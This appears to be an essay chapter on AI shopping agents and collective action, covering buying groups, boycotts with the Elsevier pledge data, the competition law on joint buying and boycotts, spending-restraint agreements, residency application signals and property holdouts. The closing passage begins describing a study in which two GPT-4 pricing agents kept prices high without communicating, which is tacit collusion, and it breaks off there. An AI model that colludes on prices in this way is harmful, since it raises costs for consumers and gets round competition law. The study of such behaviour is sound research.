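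Large shops also decide which agents can buy from them. Walmart plans to let customers register their agents and set a spending limit, such as $50, $100 or $200, according to tv3.lt's *Pirks už jus, bet su jūsų nustatyta riba*. Amazon blocks outside shopping agents while promoting its own, and in November 2025 it sued the AI company Perplexity over purchases made through its browser. A thousand households have little bargaining power with a shop that blocks their agents, unless they are willing to place the orders themselves.

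Many users would rather do that for now. In one survey reported in Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026), 66% of consumers trusted AI to compare prices but only 11% trusted it to place an order. In another, 60% said they would stop using a shopping agent after one mistake. Four British regulators, including the CMA, are preparing for wider use. The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) sets out how they will work together and how existing rules apply to personal agents.

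### When one agent buys for everyone

A buying group can form without anyone organizing it. If a million people happen to use the same company's agent, that company can bargain for all of them at once. Agranat and Gal (2025), in *Fueling Concentration*, argue that this could leave very few companies in control of the market for agents.

In the process they describe, an agent with more users can take more business away from a seller, so it gets better prices. Those prices attract more users, including some from smaller agents, and the larger user base brings still better prices. A rival with better software might still lose because it can't match the discounts. Network researchers call this preferential attachment, meaning that newcomers tend to connect to whatever already has the most connections. It typically produces a few very large hubs.

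An agent can also build up bargaining power across unrelated products. In one of Agranat and Gal's examples, an agent acts for 20% of the people who buy flashlights, 15% of those who buy tomatoes and 10% of those who buy mugs. None of these shares looks alarming on its own, but a large retailer sells all three products, and the agent can threaten to take all of that business elsewhere at once.

Agranat and Gal see several reasons why competition law might not stop this. An agent that represents a quarter of a retailer's customers could win concessions without having the market share that usually triggers rules on monopolies. Users who each choose the agent with the best prices haven't agreed on anything with one another, so treating them as conspirators would be odd. And if the agent's discounts come from the same software that makes it useful, regulators may be unable to ban the discounts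 without also banning what makes it useful. Agranat and Gal therefore want authorities to act early, by limiting how much buying power any one agent can gather and by keeping the market open to new agents.

Agranat and Gal accept that strong buyers' agents could help consumers who face a dominant seller, but worry that a dominant agent would keep the gains. In the dehumidifier example, an agent with no serious competitor could get the machine for $80 and charge its users a $19 fee, leaving them $1 better off than if they had bought alone. Suppliers could suffer too. If a powerful buyer pushed the price too low to cover the cost of developing new machines, later machines might be worse.

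The argument is theoretical, and the speed of concentration would depend on how much discounts keep growing as more buyers join. A shop might save a lot by filling one order for 1,000 machines instead of 1,000 separate orders, but little more if the order grew from 100,000 to 200,000. The buyers' threat to leave does keep growing with their numbers, so bargaining power is the greater concern.

Assurance contracts could weaken the advantage that big agent companies get from their size. If a joint purchase is open to users of any agent, someone with a little-known agent gets the same $80 price as someone with the most popular one, and doesn't need to switch to get it. The organiser could become a hub in turn, but organisers of single purchases are easier to replace than an agent that holds detailed information about a user's life. The big agent companies would have a reason to keep their users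 out of such groups.

### Why boycotts are hard to start and hard to keep up

John and Klein (2003), in *The Boycott Puzzle*, observe that boycotts happen even though two problems seem to leave individuals with no reason to take part. One is free riding. The other is the small-agent problem, where one customer's absence is too small for the company to notice.

The dehumidifier boycott has both. If a clean lake is worth $200 to each household, giving up $10 for it is worthwhile only if the household has more than a 5% chance of deciding the outcome. With thousands of customers, the chance is far lower.

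An assurance contract helps with the small-agent problem at the start of a boycott, but once it is under way, each member can still free ride on the others.

People do have other motives. *Why We Boycott* (Klein, Smith and John, 2004) surveyed consumers during a real boycott of a multinational that had closed factories. The desire to make a difference was one predictor of who took part. Those who considered the closures egregious were also more likely to boycott, but only a minority of them did. This suggests that agents would have many sympathetic customers to recruit, though some are presumably unwilling to give anything up.

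The company has reason to give in if the boycott would cost it more than stopping the dumping. If stopping would cost $200,000 a year and each lost sale costs $40 in profit, the boycott has to take away more than 5,000 sales a year. If 6,000 members each withheld one purchase a year, that would be enough. But if a third of them broke their promise, the company would lose only $160,000 and could wait. It also has reason to wait if it expects that many to break their promise.

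According to Esade's *Can individual consumers determine the success of a boycott?*, most boycotts fail. That is probably true of the boycotts that take place, but it makes the tactic look weaker than it is, because the most powerful threats may never lead to a boycott. A company that expects a large, lasting boycott has good reason to give in before it starts, so the boycotts that go ahead are disproportionately those the company thought it could survive.

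### The researchers who boycotted Elsevier

The boycott of Elsevier, the world's biggest academic publisher, relied on a public pledge with no threshold and no deposit. It began in 2012 when the mathematician Timothy Gowers criticised the company in a blog post. Researchers then signed an online petition, *The Cost of Knowledge*, to protest against high prices, the sale of journals in large bundles and Elsevier's support for restrictions on free access. They could pledge not to publish in its journals, not to review papers for them, not to do editorial work, or any combination of these.

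A reader commenting on Geist's *Elsevier Publishing Boycott Gathers Steam Among Academics* (2012) recalled an earlier attempt in 2000, when 34,000 researchers threatened to boycott their journals unless the journals made their articles free to read. The commenter wondered why the researchers hadn't put their own articles online instead, as most publishers by then allowed.

The new petition had about 7,380 signatures by 27 February 2012. By then Elsevier had withdrawn its support for a US bill that would have strengthened its paywall, as Epstein reported in *"Academic spring" sees widening boycott of Elsevier* (2012). Elsevier denied that the boycott was the reason, according to doc.surf's *The Cost of Knowledge*. If the boycott played a part, it worked through publicity and the threat of lost papers, because it could hardly have reduced how many papers Elsevier published within a few weeks.

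Four years later, Heyman, Moors and Storms checked which of about 500 signatories in chemistry and about 500 in psychology had kept the promise not to publish (*On the Cost of Knowledge*, 2016).

| What signatories had done since signing | Share |
|---|---|
| Published only with other publishers | 37% |
| Published in an Elsevier journal | 23% |
| Published nothing that the researchers could find | 19% |
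| Could not be identified | 21% |

Of the researchers who had pledged to boycott Elsevier and had published anything, 38% had broken their pledge. Chemists broke theirs more often than psychologists did. Heyman and colleagues compare the situation to a social dilemma in which a researcher hopes that others will boycott Elsevier but still publishes in its most prestigious journals.

The figure of 38% may be too harsh. Many of the signatories were junior partners on the papers and may not have chosen the journal. In chemistry, they were the sole, first or last author, usually the most influential positions, only 35% of the time. Others may not have realised that Elsevier owns journals such as *Cell*. But the figure may also be too lenient, because Heyman and colleagues couldn't count papers that Elsevier's journals had rejected and gave people the benefit of the doubt when the dates were unclear.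 They also had no comparison group of non-signatories, so the boycott may have led even people who broke the pledge to publish less with Elsevier.

If signatories in other fields behaved similarly, about 5,000 of the nearly 16,000 researchers who had signed the petition were boycotting Elsevier in 2016. That is a very small share of the world's scientists. The petition had grown to only 20,908 signatures by August 2025.

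Institutions and small groups did better. The whole editorial board of the Elsevier journal *Lingua* resigned and started a competing journal, *Glossa*. In 2015 the association of Dutch universities began asking editors of Elsevier's journals to resign, and soon afterwards reached a deal that would gradually make articles by Dutch researchers free to read. In early 2026 Sheffield, Lancaster and Surrey joined three other British universities in declining Elsevier's latest offer, according to Inside Higher Ed's *U.K. Universities Decline New Elsevier Deal* (2026).

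These cases avoid much of the temptation that individual researchers faced. Members of an editorial board know one another, and everyone can see who has resigned. A university that cancels a subscription does so for thousands of readers at once, and no reader can secretly renew it. The university also saves money directly by refusing to buy, whereas a chemist who turned down a leading journal gave up something valuable and got nothing personally in return.

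### What agents could add to a boycott

Counting pledges is the easiest part for agents. They could collect pledges from verified customers and show the company, before the boycott starts, how many sales it stands to lose. They could also allow for broken pledges. If the dehumidifier boycott needs 5,000 people to stay away and 38% are likely to give in, the threshold should be about 8,100 pledges. This estimate is rough because the 38% comes from researchers, whose careers are quite different from household shopping. Agents could also hide names until the group reached its threshold, so that early signatories wouldn't have to worry about standing out.

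Once the boycott begins, an agent could keep its user from breaking it by accident, for example by pointing out that *Cell* belongs to Elsevier or that a supermarket's own-brand dehumidifier comes from the factory on the lake. It could also suggest the nearest substitute and tell its user how long the boycott is likely to last.

Deliberate cheating is harder to stop. A user can tell an agent to refuse purchases from the shop for 90 days, and the agent could prove to the other members that it received that instruction. But the user can still buy the machine in person, so a boycott of expensive goods may also need deposits. If only a quarter of secret purchases were discovered, each deposit would have to exceed $40, which many sympathisers would consider a lot to risk on a boycott.

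For small purchases, inconvenience might be enough to keep people in a boycott. Ofgem's customers gave up about £300 a year to avoid the bother of switching suppliers. If people get used to having an agent do their shopping, many likewise won't bother to go around it to gain $10.

A more reliable approach is to remove the temptation by combining the boycott with a joint purchase. Suppose the agents arrange for a rival shop to sell members an equally good dehumidifier for $95. Each member gains $15 by buying there and only $10 by going back to the first shop. Nobody needs to put down a deposit, and the first shop still loses the sales. The rival has good reason to offer the discount because it wins thousands of customers.

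Settling the rival's price before a boycott would be important. In *The Competitive Effects of Consumer Boycotts*, Haan models two competing firms and shows that the threat of boycotts can raise both firms' expected profits. A firm gains more from a boycott of its competitor, which increases its market power, than it loses from a boycott of itself. In this model, stronger boycotts also make firms do more of what consumers want, so consumers may get both better conduct and higher prices. A price agreed in advance would protect the boycotters, but not the rival's other customers.

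The first shop could respond by cutting its price to $90. A member would then gain $20 by buying there and $15 by buying from the rival, so the temptation would return. But the shop would have to give everyone the discount unless it could tell boycotters from loyal customers. If it sells 30,000 machines a year, a $10 discount would lose it $300,000, more than it would cost to stop the dumping.

A boycott also needs a clear ending. If customers leave for good whatever the shop does, the shop gains nothing by changing its ways. Agents could promise to lift the boycott once an inspector confirms that the dumping has stopped, which would be a conditional commitment to the shop as well as among the members. The promise should not oblige members to buy from the shop again, because those who have found that they prefer the rival's machine won't want to go back.

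### The law on buying together

EU competition law poses little risk to households that buy for themselves. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty on competition forbids agreements that restrict competition between "undertakings", which means bodies engaged in economic activity. A café buying coffee beans is an undertaking, and so is the company that runs the buying agent, but a family buying a dehumidifier for its home is not.

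In its 2023 guidelines, the European Commission considers joint purchasing by businesses unlikely to be a problem if the members' combined share is no more than 15% in both the market where they buy and the market where they sell. It distinguishes joint purchasing from a buyers' cartel, in which competitors agree on what they will pay but each deals with suppliers as if acting alone. Openly negotiating for a group is one sign that the arrangement is genuine. The Commission also generally accepts a group's threat to temporarily stop ordering some products as part of normal bargaining.

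Twenty cafés might all use the same agent. If it tells roasters that it is negotiating for all twenty, the arrangement looks like a purchasing group. If it sends twenty separate offers at the same low price and lets the roasters believe the offers are independent, the arrangement looks much more like a cartel, even if no café owner knew about the others. Agranat and Gal's worry about punishing unwitting users applies here. It would make more sense to hold the agent's provider responsible.

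American law is similar but relies less on fixed numbers. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), a case about office-supply shops that bought jointly, the Supreme Court recognised that buying cooperatives can lower costs and make markets more competitive. Courts therefore usually weigh their benefits against their harms. But the law also protects sellers from powerful buyers. In *Mandeville Island Farms* (1948), the Court held that sugar refiners could not agree on the price they would pay farmers for beets.

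For many years the federal authorities said they would not normally challenge joint purchasing in health care if it covered less than 35% of a product's sales and cost each member less than 20% of its revenue. They withdrew that guidance in 2023, which left business buying groups with less certainty. A case against households pooling their orders for dehumidifiers would be surprising, although consumers, unlike labour unions, have no express exemption from the Sherman Act.

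### The law on refusing to buy

Two US Supreme Court cases mark the legal limits of boycotts. In 1966 Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, stopped buying from white merchants after local leaders failed to meet their demands for racial equality, such as the hiring of Black police officers. The merchants sued and won more than $1.2 million in the state courts. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Supreme Court overturned the judgment. It held that the First Amendment protected the peaceful boycott and that participants could be liable only for losses caused by violence or threats of violence.

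To deal with secret purchases, the boycotters had also stationed "store watchers" outside the shops to write down the names of Black customers who went in. Organisers then read the names aloud at meetings and printed them in a local paper. The Court held that such speech didn't lose its protection just because it might embarrass people into joining. There would therefore be good precedent for an agent that published an accurate list of members who had broken their pledge. But people might not sign up if they could be named in this way, and some of the customers named in Mississippi suffered violence.

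In the second case, about 100 lawyers in Washington, DC, represented poor defendants for hourly fees paid by the city. In 1983 they jointly refused new cases until the city raised the fees, which it soon did. The fees had been very low, and many people agreed they should rise, but the Court held in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) that the lawyers had illegally fixed prices. It distinguished them from the Mississippi boycotters, who had sought equal treatment rather than a financial advantage for themselves.

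The households on the lake are much closer to the Mississippi boycotters. They are customers who want the shop to stop polluting, and none of them gains financially. The 10,000 sellers who might leave an online marketplace together over its fees are closer to the lawyers, because they compete with one another and want better terms for their own businesses. Their agents could organise a walkout within minutes, but doing so could create a written record of an illegal agreement.

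A consumer boycott that aims only at a lower price falls between the two cases. The boycotters, like the lawyers, want to gain financially, but they aren't competing sellers. The Court hasn't decided such a case. Until it does, an organiser would be safer presenting the group's demand as an offer to buy 1,000 dehumidifiers at $80 than as a promise that nobody will buy one at $100, even though the shop would understand much the same thing from either.

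## When an agreement to hold back can stop an arms race

In the contest of ten users for a prize of 100, open competition leaves each user 1 ahead on average, while spending only 1 each would leave them 9 ahead on average. To hold spending to that level, they need a restraint agreement, a conditional agreement among competitors to limit what each spends. Their agents could agree on a limit of 1 in seconds, but each agent could also work out how much its user would gain by breaking it.

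### How large the deposit has to be

If nine users keep to the limit, they spend 9 in total. When the tenth spends *x*, one more unit adds 900 / (*x* + 9)² to the tenth's expected winnings. This equals the unit's cost of 1 when *x* + 9 is 30, so the most profitable way to cheat is to spend 21. The cheat then nets 49, 40 more than an honest member gets.

Suppose each user puts down a deposit *D*, and a cheat loses it with probability *q*. Keeping the agreement pays if

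9 > 49 − *qD*, which means *D* > 40 / *q*

The deposit therefore has to be more than 40 if the organiser catches every cheat, and more than 80 if it catches half of them.

A looser limit needs a much smaller deposit, because cheating is less profitable when the others are spending more. If they spend *Y* in total, a cheat's highest possible payoff is (10 − √*Y*)².

| Limit on each user | Each nets if all comply | A cheat nets | Deposit must exceed, if every cheat is caught |
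|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 49 | 40 |
| 3 | 7 | 23.1 | 16.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 10.8 | 5.8 |
| 7 | 3 | 4.3 | 1.3 |

A limit of 5 gives each user half the gain over open competition that a limit of 1 would, but requires only about a seventh of the deposit. If deposits are hard to raise, the limit of 5 is probably the better choice.

These figures assume that the other nine spend exactly what the agreement allows. Fligler's stricter standard requires the forfeit to exceed the largest gain from defecting, whatever the others do. With a limit of 1 in this contest, that gain is 45, which occurs when the other nine spend only 4 in total, so a deposit just above 45 would meet the standard.

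Even a deposit of 40 is large relative to the prize. If a job is worth $10,000 more to an applicant than their next best option, the deposit has to be over $4,000, or over $8,000 if half of the cheats escape. An unemployed applicant is unlikely to have that much.

### When somebody stays out

Now suppose that some users never sign, while the members remain bound to spend 1. A single outsider is in the same position as a cheat with no deposit to lose, and spends 21. With two outsiders, each keeps adding effort until

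100(8 + *x*) / (8 + 2*x*)² = 1

which happens at about 24.5. Total spending is then 57, so each of the eight members has a one-in-57 chance of winning 100, worth 1.75, and has paid 1 for it.

| Outsiders | Each member nets | Each outsider nets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | – |
| One | 2.3 | 49 |
| Two | 0.75 | 18 |
| Three | 0.43 | 9 |
| All ten | – | 1 |

Members of the agreement still do better than in open competition if one user is outside it, but worse if two are. Even with one outsider, the agreement would probably collapse, because a second user can then get 18 by leaving and only 2.3 by staying.

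Outsiders do less harm to the members of an agreement when it funds a public good than when it limits spending in a contest. If eight of ten households pay for the $400 drain, the two that don't pay take nothing away from the eight, who each come out $50 ahead. In a contest, everything an outsider spends lowers the members' chances of winning.

Members could respond by raising their limit when somebody stays out. If nine of them act as a single bidder against one outsider, each side spends 25 and wins half the time. The members then net 2.8 each, and the outsider's payoff falls from 49 to 25. With two outsiders, the members still net 1.4 each, which beats open competition. But a lone outsider still gets 25, compared with 9 from joining, and so has good reason to stay out.

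Bloch, Sánchez-Pagés and Soubeyran found the same pattern in *When does universal peace prevail?* (2002), which uses a related model where groups compete for a prize that the winning group shares. One player always gains by leaving a universal agreement if the others stay together, though less if the others coordinate their spending. But if the agreement collapses when anyone leaves, nobody wants to leave. When players form groups one after another and foresee how the rest will respond, the universal agreement is the only equilibrium.

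This suggests adding a release clause. The agreement takes effect only if all ten users sign, and it frees everyone if an outsider escalates. Someone who refuses to sign can then expect 1 instead of 49, while signing brings 9 if the others sign too. But every signature is needed, so one refusal or unanswered message prevents the agreement from taking effect, as with the drain that needed all ten households. If 500 job applicants are each 99% likely to sign, the chance that all of them do is below 1%.

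The release also has to come early enough for members to respond. If an outsider submits 21 units of effort a minute before the deadline, members can respond only if their agents are watching and have permission to submit more effort.

Newcomers are also a problem, because a successful agreement makes the contest more attractive to enter. In open competition, an eleventh contestant could expect to net 0.83. Against ten members who each spend 1, the newcomer can spend about 22 and net 47. A release clause removes that reward, but each time it takes effect, the members return to open competition. In a job market where new applicants arrive every day, the agreement might hardly ever be in force. Such an agreement needs a closed list of competitors, such as the teams in a league or the bidders who have qualified for a contract.

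### Contests that come round again

If the same people compete repeatedly, the prospect of future rounds can partly replace a deposit. Boudreau and Shunda (2015), in *Tacit Collusion in Repeated Contests with Noise*, modelled contestants who spend nothing until someone else does. After that first breach, everyone competes openly for good. The model also includes some luck, which has the same effect as crediting each contestant with a little effort at the start.

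With ten contestants, a prize of 100 and a credit of one unit each, a cheat gains 40 in the first round and then loses 8 in every later round. Holding back is worthwhile if the next round matters at least 83% as much as the current one. For contestants who care equally about now and later, this requires at least an 83% chance of another round after each one, or an average of at least about six rounds.

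Someone who hopes to find a job next month isn't looking far enough ahead to keep an agreement to hold back. Firms that bid against each other every year might keep one, as long as they can see what the others spent. In the model, restraint is harder to sustain when the prize is larger and easier when luck matters more.

### The judges who agreed to wait

American federal judges seem like good candidates for such an agreement. They compete every year for the best law students as clerks, mostly against the same rivals, and they often hold their jobs for decades. Their arms race is over timing, because a judge who makes offers earlier gets first pick. Judges who hire very early have to choose among students with hardly any grades.

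Federal judges have tried several times to stop the race to hire law clerks early. In September 1998, the Judicial Conference, the federal courts' policy-making body, abandoned one attempt to regulate the timing of hiring, according to *The Market for Federal Judicial Law Clerks* (Avery, Jolls and colleagues, 2001). A later scheme, the Federal Law Clerk Hiring Plan, asked judges not to hire until a set date in a student's third year of law school.

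Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* explains how that plan failed. A handful of judges refused to take part from the start. Hundreds of judges' offices were competing, it was hard to see who had hired whom, and nobody enforced the dates. More judges hired early each year, and those who waited risked losing the candidates they wanted. In January 2013 the D.C. Circuit, a prestigious appeals court in Washington, withdrew because following the plan was "no longer fair and equitable to either students or judges". The plan collapsed soon afterwards, because judges elsewhere had been waiting for strong candidates who were themselves waiting for a chance to work at that court.

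The judges were a fixed group who would be dealing with one another for years, but they couldn't easily see what the others were doing and had nothing at stake. Their only response to cheating was to abandon the whole plan. The D.C. Circuit's judges did keep a smaller agreement among themselves to give candidates a reasonable time to consider each offer.

The *Ad Hoc Committee Announcement of Federal Law Clerk Hiring Plan* (2018) revived the idea, with hiring to begin after a student's second year. Compliance with this version is now weakening too. *Unraveling in law clerk recruitment, along political lines* (2026) quotes a Harvard Crimson report that a growing number of judges, disproportionately conservative ones, recruit Harvard students during their first year. Most judges still follow the timetable, possibly because conservative and liberal judges often want different students, so early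 hiring by one group does less harm to the other.

Notice & Comment had argued against the revival because a broken plan is worse than no plan. In the ten-user contest, this holds when two users stay outside the agreement, but not when only one does. Whether it holds for judges therefore depends on how many defect and how directly they compete with those who don't.

### Rationing signals instead of applications

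Medical graduates in the United States have had an arms race over applications for hospital training posts, called residencies. *Oh, the Places You Will Go?* (Mahoney, Flores and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average number of applications rose in every specialty over about a decade and doubled in many. Hospitals couldn't tell who was really interested, since an applicant can tell every hospital that it is their first choice.

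Several specialties now give each applicant a fixed number of signals to attach to the applications they care about most. Applicants can still apply wherever they like. Hatley, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Changing Signaling Volume Impacts the Importance of Away Rotations*, give figures for otolaryngology, the surgery of the ear, nose and throat:

| Year | Signals allowed | Applications per person | Interview offers per person |
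|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0 | 70 | 17.2 |
| 2021 | 5 | 74 | 13.6 |
| 2022 | 4 | 75 | 12.8 |
| 2023 | 7 | 79 | 15.3 |
| 2024 | 25 | 47 | 13.4 |

A handful of signals did not reduce applications, but with 25, the average number fell by 40% in a year. These figures come from a voluntary survey that 28% of applicants answered, and only one year had 25 signals, but urology shows a similar pattern. The specialty raised its allowance from 5 signals to 30, and applications per person fell from 67.5 in 2024 to 44.1 in 2026, according to Nwogu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Society of Academic Urology*. Interview offers stayed at about 14.

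Applicants with 25 signals probably send fewer applications because a hospital that doesn't receive a signal assumes they aren't interested, which makes an application without one nearly worthless. *Analyzing Otolaryngology Signaling Match Trends Between 2018‐2024 With Other Surgical Specialties* reports that 95.5% of successful otolaryngology applicants in 2024 had signalled the programme that took them, compared with less than 40% in the first year. Hatley and colleagues suggest that the allowance may act as an unofficial cap on applications. This cap needs no deposits or unanimous vote, because the service that issues the signals limits each applicant to 25.

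Applicants can still compete in other ways. Many spend several weeks working at a hospital they hope to join, at an average cost of $1,537 per visit. They averaged 2.2 of these visits in 2020 and 2.7 in 2024. A visit still multiplied the odds of getting a place at that hospital by about ten, so applicants had little reason to cut back. An agreement that limits only one kind of effort may push people towards another.

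Fewer applications or clearer signals also don't always reduce the recipient's work. *Inaugural year of preference signaling in im subspecialty fellowships* reports that directors of specialist training in internal medicine said signals helped them choose whom to interview but didn't reduce the time they spent reviewing applications. In haematology and oncology, where most programmes get more than 400 applications, a quarter of programmes read only those with a signal, which saves time but makes the signal compulsory.

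### What is lost when applicants hold back

An applicant who sends fewer applications saves everyone effort, but might have been a very good match for a hospital they didn't apply to. Urology's steady interview numbers don't rule out such missed matches. Hospitals fill roughly the same number of interview slots each year, so total offers would stay flat even if some went to less suitable people. Comparing how well the new doctors did and whether they stayed would be more informative.

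Some applicants will probably lose more than others. Dermatology gives applicants 3 gold signals and 25 silver ones. *Mentorship in a changing dermatology landscape* warns that people without a good mentor may misjudge their chances and fail to signal a hospital that would have suited them. Personal agents could give everyone advice on where to signal, although identical agents might send all their users to the same few hospitals.

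Scarcity can also make signals more informative, because each one shows that the applicant chose that employer over others. *Optimal Signaling Mechanisms for One-round Matching Markets* (Dani, Harris and colleagues, 2026) studies a market with equal numbers of applicants and employers, in which each employer can make one offer and preferences are random. If employers chose at random, about 63% of applicants would get an offer. If each applicant sends one signal, and only employers that receive none choose at random, the share rises to 74.5%. Adding more identical signals then lowers the share, because each reveals less about the applicant's preferences. If employers make offers only to applicants who signalled them, the share is highest, at about 68%, when each applicant sends three identical signals. Signals that show whether an employer is an applicant's first, second or third choice do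 better, with the share approaching 75.5% as applicants send more of them.

The best number of signals in these models is far lower than residencies now allow. But the models count how many people get offers and leave out the time spent reading applications, which larger allowances seem to reduce. The dermatologists' gold and silver signals are a sensible attempt to get more people offers while also reducing reading time. Dani and colleagues cite earlier work showing that signals can reduce the number of matches when almost everyone's preferences are alike and known in advance.

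Suppose 500 job applicants cut their applications from 100 each to 20. Recruiters would receive 40,000 fewer and, at two minutes each, save about 1,300 hours. If 100 of the applicants get jobs, that is 13 hours per hire. An employer might well spend 13 hours to get a slightly better match in a job that lasts for years. But if agents wrote the extra applications from a template and sent them to every opening they could find, those applications probably gave employers very little information.

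### Caps, fees and lotteries

Whoever receives applications can often limit them more easily than the applicants can agree to hold back. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, had noticed some scientists "submitting large numbers of applications", according to UIC's *NIH to Limit AI Use, Cap P.I. Grant Applications*. Since 25 September 2025, it has accepted no more than six a year from each lead researcher, excluding training and conference grants, according to Ohio State University's staff guidance. The cap applies to newcomers as well as established scientists. The agency doesn't need deposits to enforce it, because it can reject a seventh application.

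A cap on the number of applications doesn't limit the work that goes into each one. Freelancer.com already limited the number of bids when its workers began using AI to tailor their letters. The NIH also says it won't treat applications substantially developed by AI as original, but AI use is much harder to check than the number of applications.

Fees protect the recipient better than they protect the users. Suppose agents have cut the cost of a unit of effort to 0.1, so each of the ten users produces 90 units at a cost of 9. If the recipient charges a fee of 0.9 per unit, effort falls back to 9 units each. But each user still pays 9, made up of 0.9 for the agent and 8.1 in fees. Users gain only if the recipient returns the fees in equal fixed sums or spends them on something users value. In public services, fees also have the access problem that Schmitz and colleagues raised.

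A partial lottery leaves the money with the users. The recipient could give everyone some free tickets, plus one more for each unit of effort. Under Boudreau and Shunda's formula, with effort at its original cost of 1, a user with five free tickets spends 4 instead of 9 and nets 6. With nine free tickets, nobody spends anything and each user nets 10. The recipient has to verify identities, because anyone who enters under several names gets several sets of free tickets. The recipient also gives up some of its ability to choose the winner, so lotteries make most sense when effort reveals little about who deserves the prize.

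When one recipient or a shared platform handles all the entries, a rule it sets will usually work better than an agreement among users, because it can see every entry and no one can opt out. An agreement among users is more useful when there is no common gatekeeper. A single employer can limit how many applications it accepts from one person, but not how many that person sends to other firms. Users may also have to act for themselves if the recipient profits from the race, as a website does when it charges for each bid. In the judges' case, the judges were both the competitors and the recipients, and nobody above them was willing to impose a date.

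Agents could also organise users to ask for a rule. If 300 of 500 applicants want a limit of 20 applications each, they can ask the job board, which can apply the limit to all 500 and check compliance in its own records. The request doesn't need unanimous support, and signing it doesn't put anyone at a disadvantage. In the ten-user contest, a universal limit of 1 raises everybody's payoff from 1 to 9, so even a user who would have stayed out of a voluntary agreement has reason to support it. A user who is still the only one with an agent, and is netting 81, would oppose it.

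## Holdouts, cartels and rival groups

Agents that can help 300 job applicants make a joint request can also help five landlords agree on a rent increase. Easier coordination helps a group whether or not outsiders benefit, and it gives individual members new ways to exploit the group.

### The last house on the street

A developer wants to replace ten houses with flats and needs all ten owners to sell. Each owner would accept $20,000 above the market price, and the developer can afford $300,000 above it in total, so the sale would create a gain of $100,000. But once nine owners have agreed at $20,000 each, the tenth can demand up to $120,000 and take the entire gain. Every owner would therefore like to be the last to agree, but if they all ask for $120,000, the developer goes elsewhere.

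Economists call an owner who does this a holdout. Krier suggests that the owners form a bargaining club. Each owner privately enters the lowest price they would accept, and software turns these figures into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Krier argues that honesty is then the best strategy, because overstating a minimum might prevent the deal and doesn't increase an owner's payment, since everyone gets the same clearing price.

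The second reason fails for the owner whose minimum sets the price. Suppose three owners have minimums of $20,000, $30,000 and $50,000. If all three must consent and all get the same price, that price has to be at least $50,000. The first two owners gain nothing by exaggerating slightly. But if the third claims to need $70,000, all three get $70,000, as long as the developer can afford $210,000. No owner can be sure that somebody else's minimum is higher, so each has some reason to exaggerate.

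A common price also blocks deals that would benefit both sides. The three owners would accept a total of $100,000, but the club has to ask for $150,000, so a developer who can pay only $120,000 walks away. Paying each owner the minimum they state would avoid this, but then every owner would gain by overstating it.

One payment rule does make honesty the best strategy. Under it, each owner gets the most they could have asked for without preventing the deal. The figure an owner states then affects whether the deal happens, but not how much they get. With a developer who can pay $120,000, the three owners would get $40,000, $50,000 and $70,000. That totals $160,000, so someone else would have to provide the remaining $40,000.

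### Why a cleverer rule won't fix it

The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that this is a general problem. Their theorem concerns a buyer and a seller who each privately know what an item is worth to them, when neither can be sure that a worthwhile deal exists. If both can walk away and nobody subsidises them, no rule can guarantee a trade whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does.

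The theorem applies to values that can fall anywhere in a range, but two possible values on each side are enough to show the reasoning. Suppose the developer needs one more house. The owner's minimum price is either the market price or $90,000 above it, and the developer can pay at most either $10,000 or $100,000 above the market price. All four combinations are equally likely.

| | Developer can pay $10,000 | Developer can pay $100,000 |
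|---|---|---|
| **Owner needs $0** | Gain of $10,000 | Gain of $100,000 |
| **Owner needs $90,000** | No worthwhile deal | Gain of $10,000 |

An owner who needs nothing extra could claim to need $90,000. Under a rule that completes every worthwhile deal, this owner would still sell to the richer developer, who turns up half the time, and would get at least $90,000. Lying is therefore worth at least $45,000 on average, so the owner must expect at least that much for being honest. In the same way, the richer developer could claim to have only $10,000, and must also expect at least $45,000 for being honest. The owner who needs nothing extra and the richer developer each turn up half the time, so honesty costs an average of at least $45,000 per negotiation, but trading creates an average of only $30,000. Unless someone adds the missing $15,000, some worthwhile deals will fail.

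The loss can be modest when only two parties bargain. If both amounts are equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100,000, the best possible rule completes only 56% of worthwhile deals but captures 84% of the total gain, because the deals that fail are the ones with the least to gain. The problem is far worse with many owners, as Mailath and Postlewaite showed. Agents may also bring real bargaining closer to what the theorem predicts. People often state an honest price out of habit or because they can't work out the best exaggeration, but an agent could calculate it.

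### Paying tax on the price you name

Krier's second remedy is a fee for people who keep naming absurd prices. Under what economists call a Harberger tax, owners state what their property is worth and regularly pay a percentage of that figure, so someone who claims $10 million to block a development owes tax on the full amount. In the usual version, anyone may buy the property at the stated price, which discourages owners from naming a low figure to save tax.

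The right tax rate depends on how often buyers appear. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that someone will pay the owner's true price. Adding $1,000 to the stated price is then worth about $50 a year to the owner. The higher price also loses a few sales, but an owner doesn't mind missing a sale at exactly their true price. A 5% tax on that $1,000 also costs $50, so the owner has no reason to exaggerate. Owners would overstate their price if the tax were lower, and if it were higher they would understate it and might lose a home they wanted to keep.

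Even the right rate has drawbacks. On a $400,000 house, 5% is $20,000 a year, which few households could pay unless the government returned the money to them. A lower rate does little to stop a sudden holdout. At 1% a year, an owner who raised the price by $100,000 for the month in which a developer was negotiating would pay only $83 more. To prevent this, owners would have to commit to their prices long before any developer arrived.

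Krier would also make any group that vetoes a project compensate the people who would have benefited from it, such as tenants who now face higher rents. This would make vetoes expensive, but it would also transfer part of the legal right from the owners to those tenants, who would then have a reason to overstate their losses.

A simpler solution is to stop requiring unanimity. If the law let eight owners out of ten accept an offer for the whole row, no single owner could capture the entire gain. But an owner who wouldn't leave at any price would then have to go. A developer who can build on any of several streets doesn't need such a law, because the owners on each street compete with those on the others.

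### Sellers whose agents keep prices high

Owners who bargain as a group are close to being a cartel, a group of sellers who agree to keep prices up. Agents can have a similar effect on prices without any agreement. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents sell competing products for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both sellers' recent prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written in the previous round. The agents couldn't send messages, and their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention cooperation.

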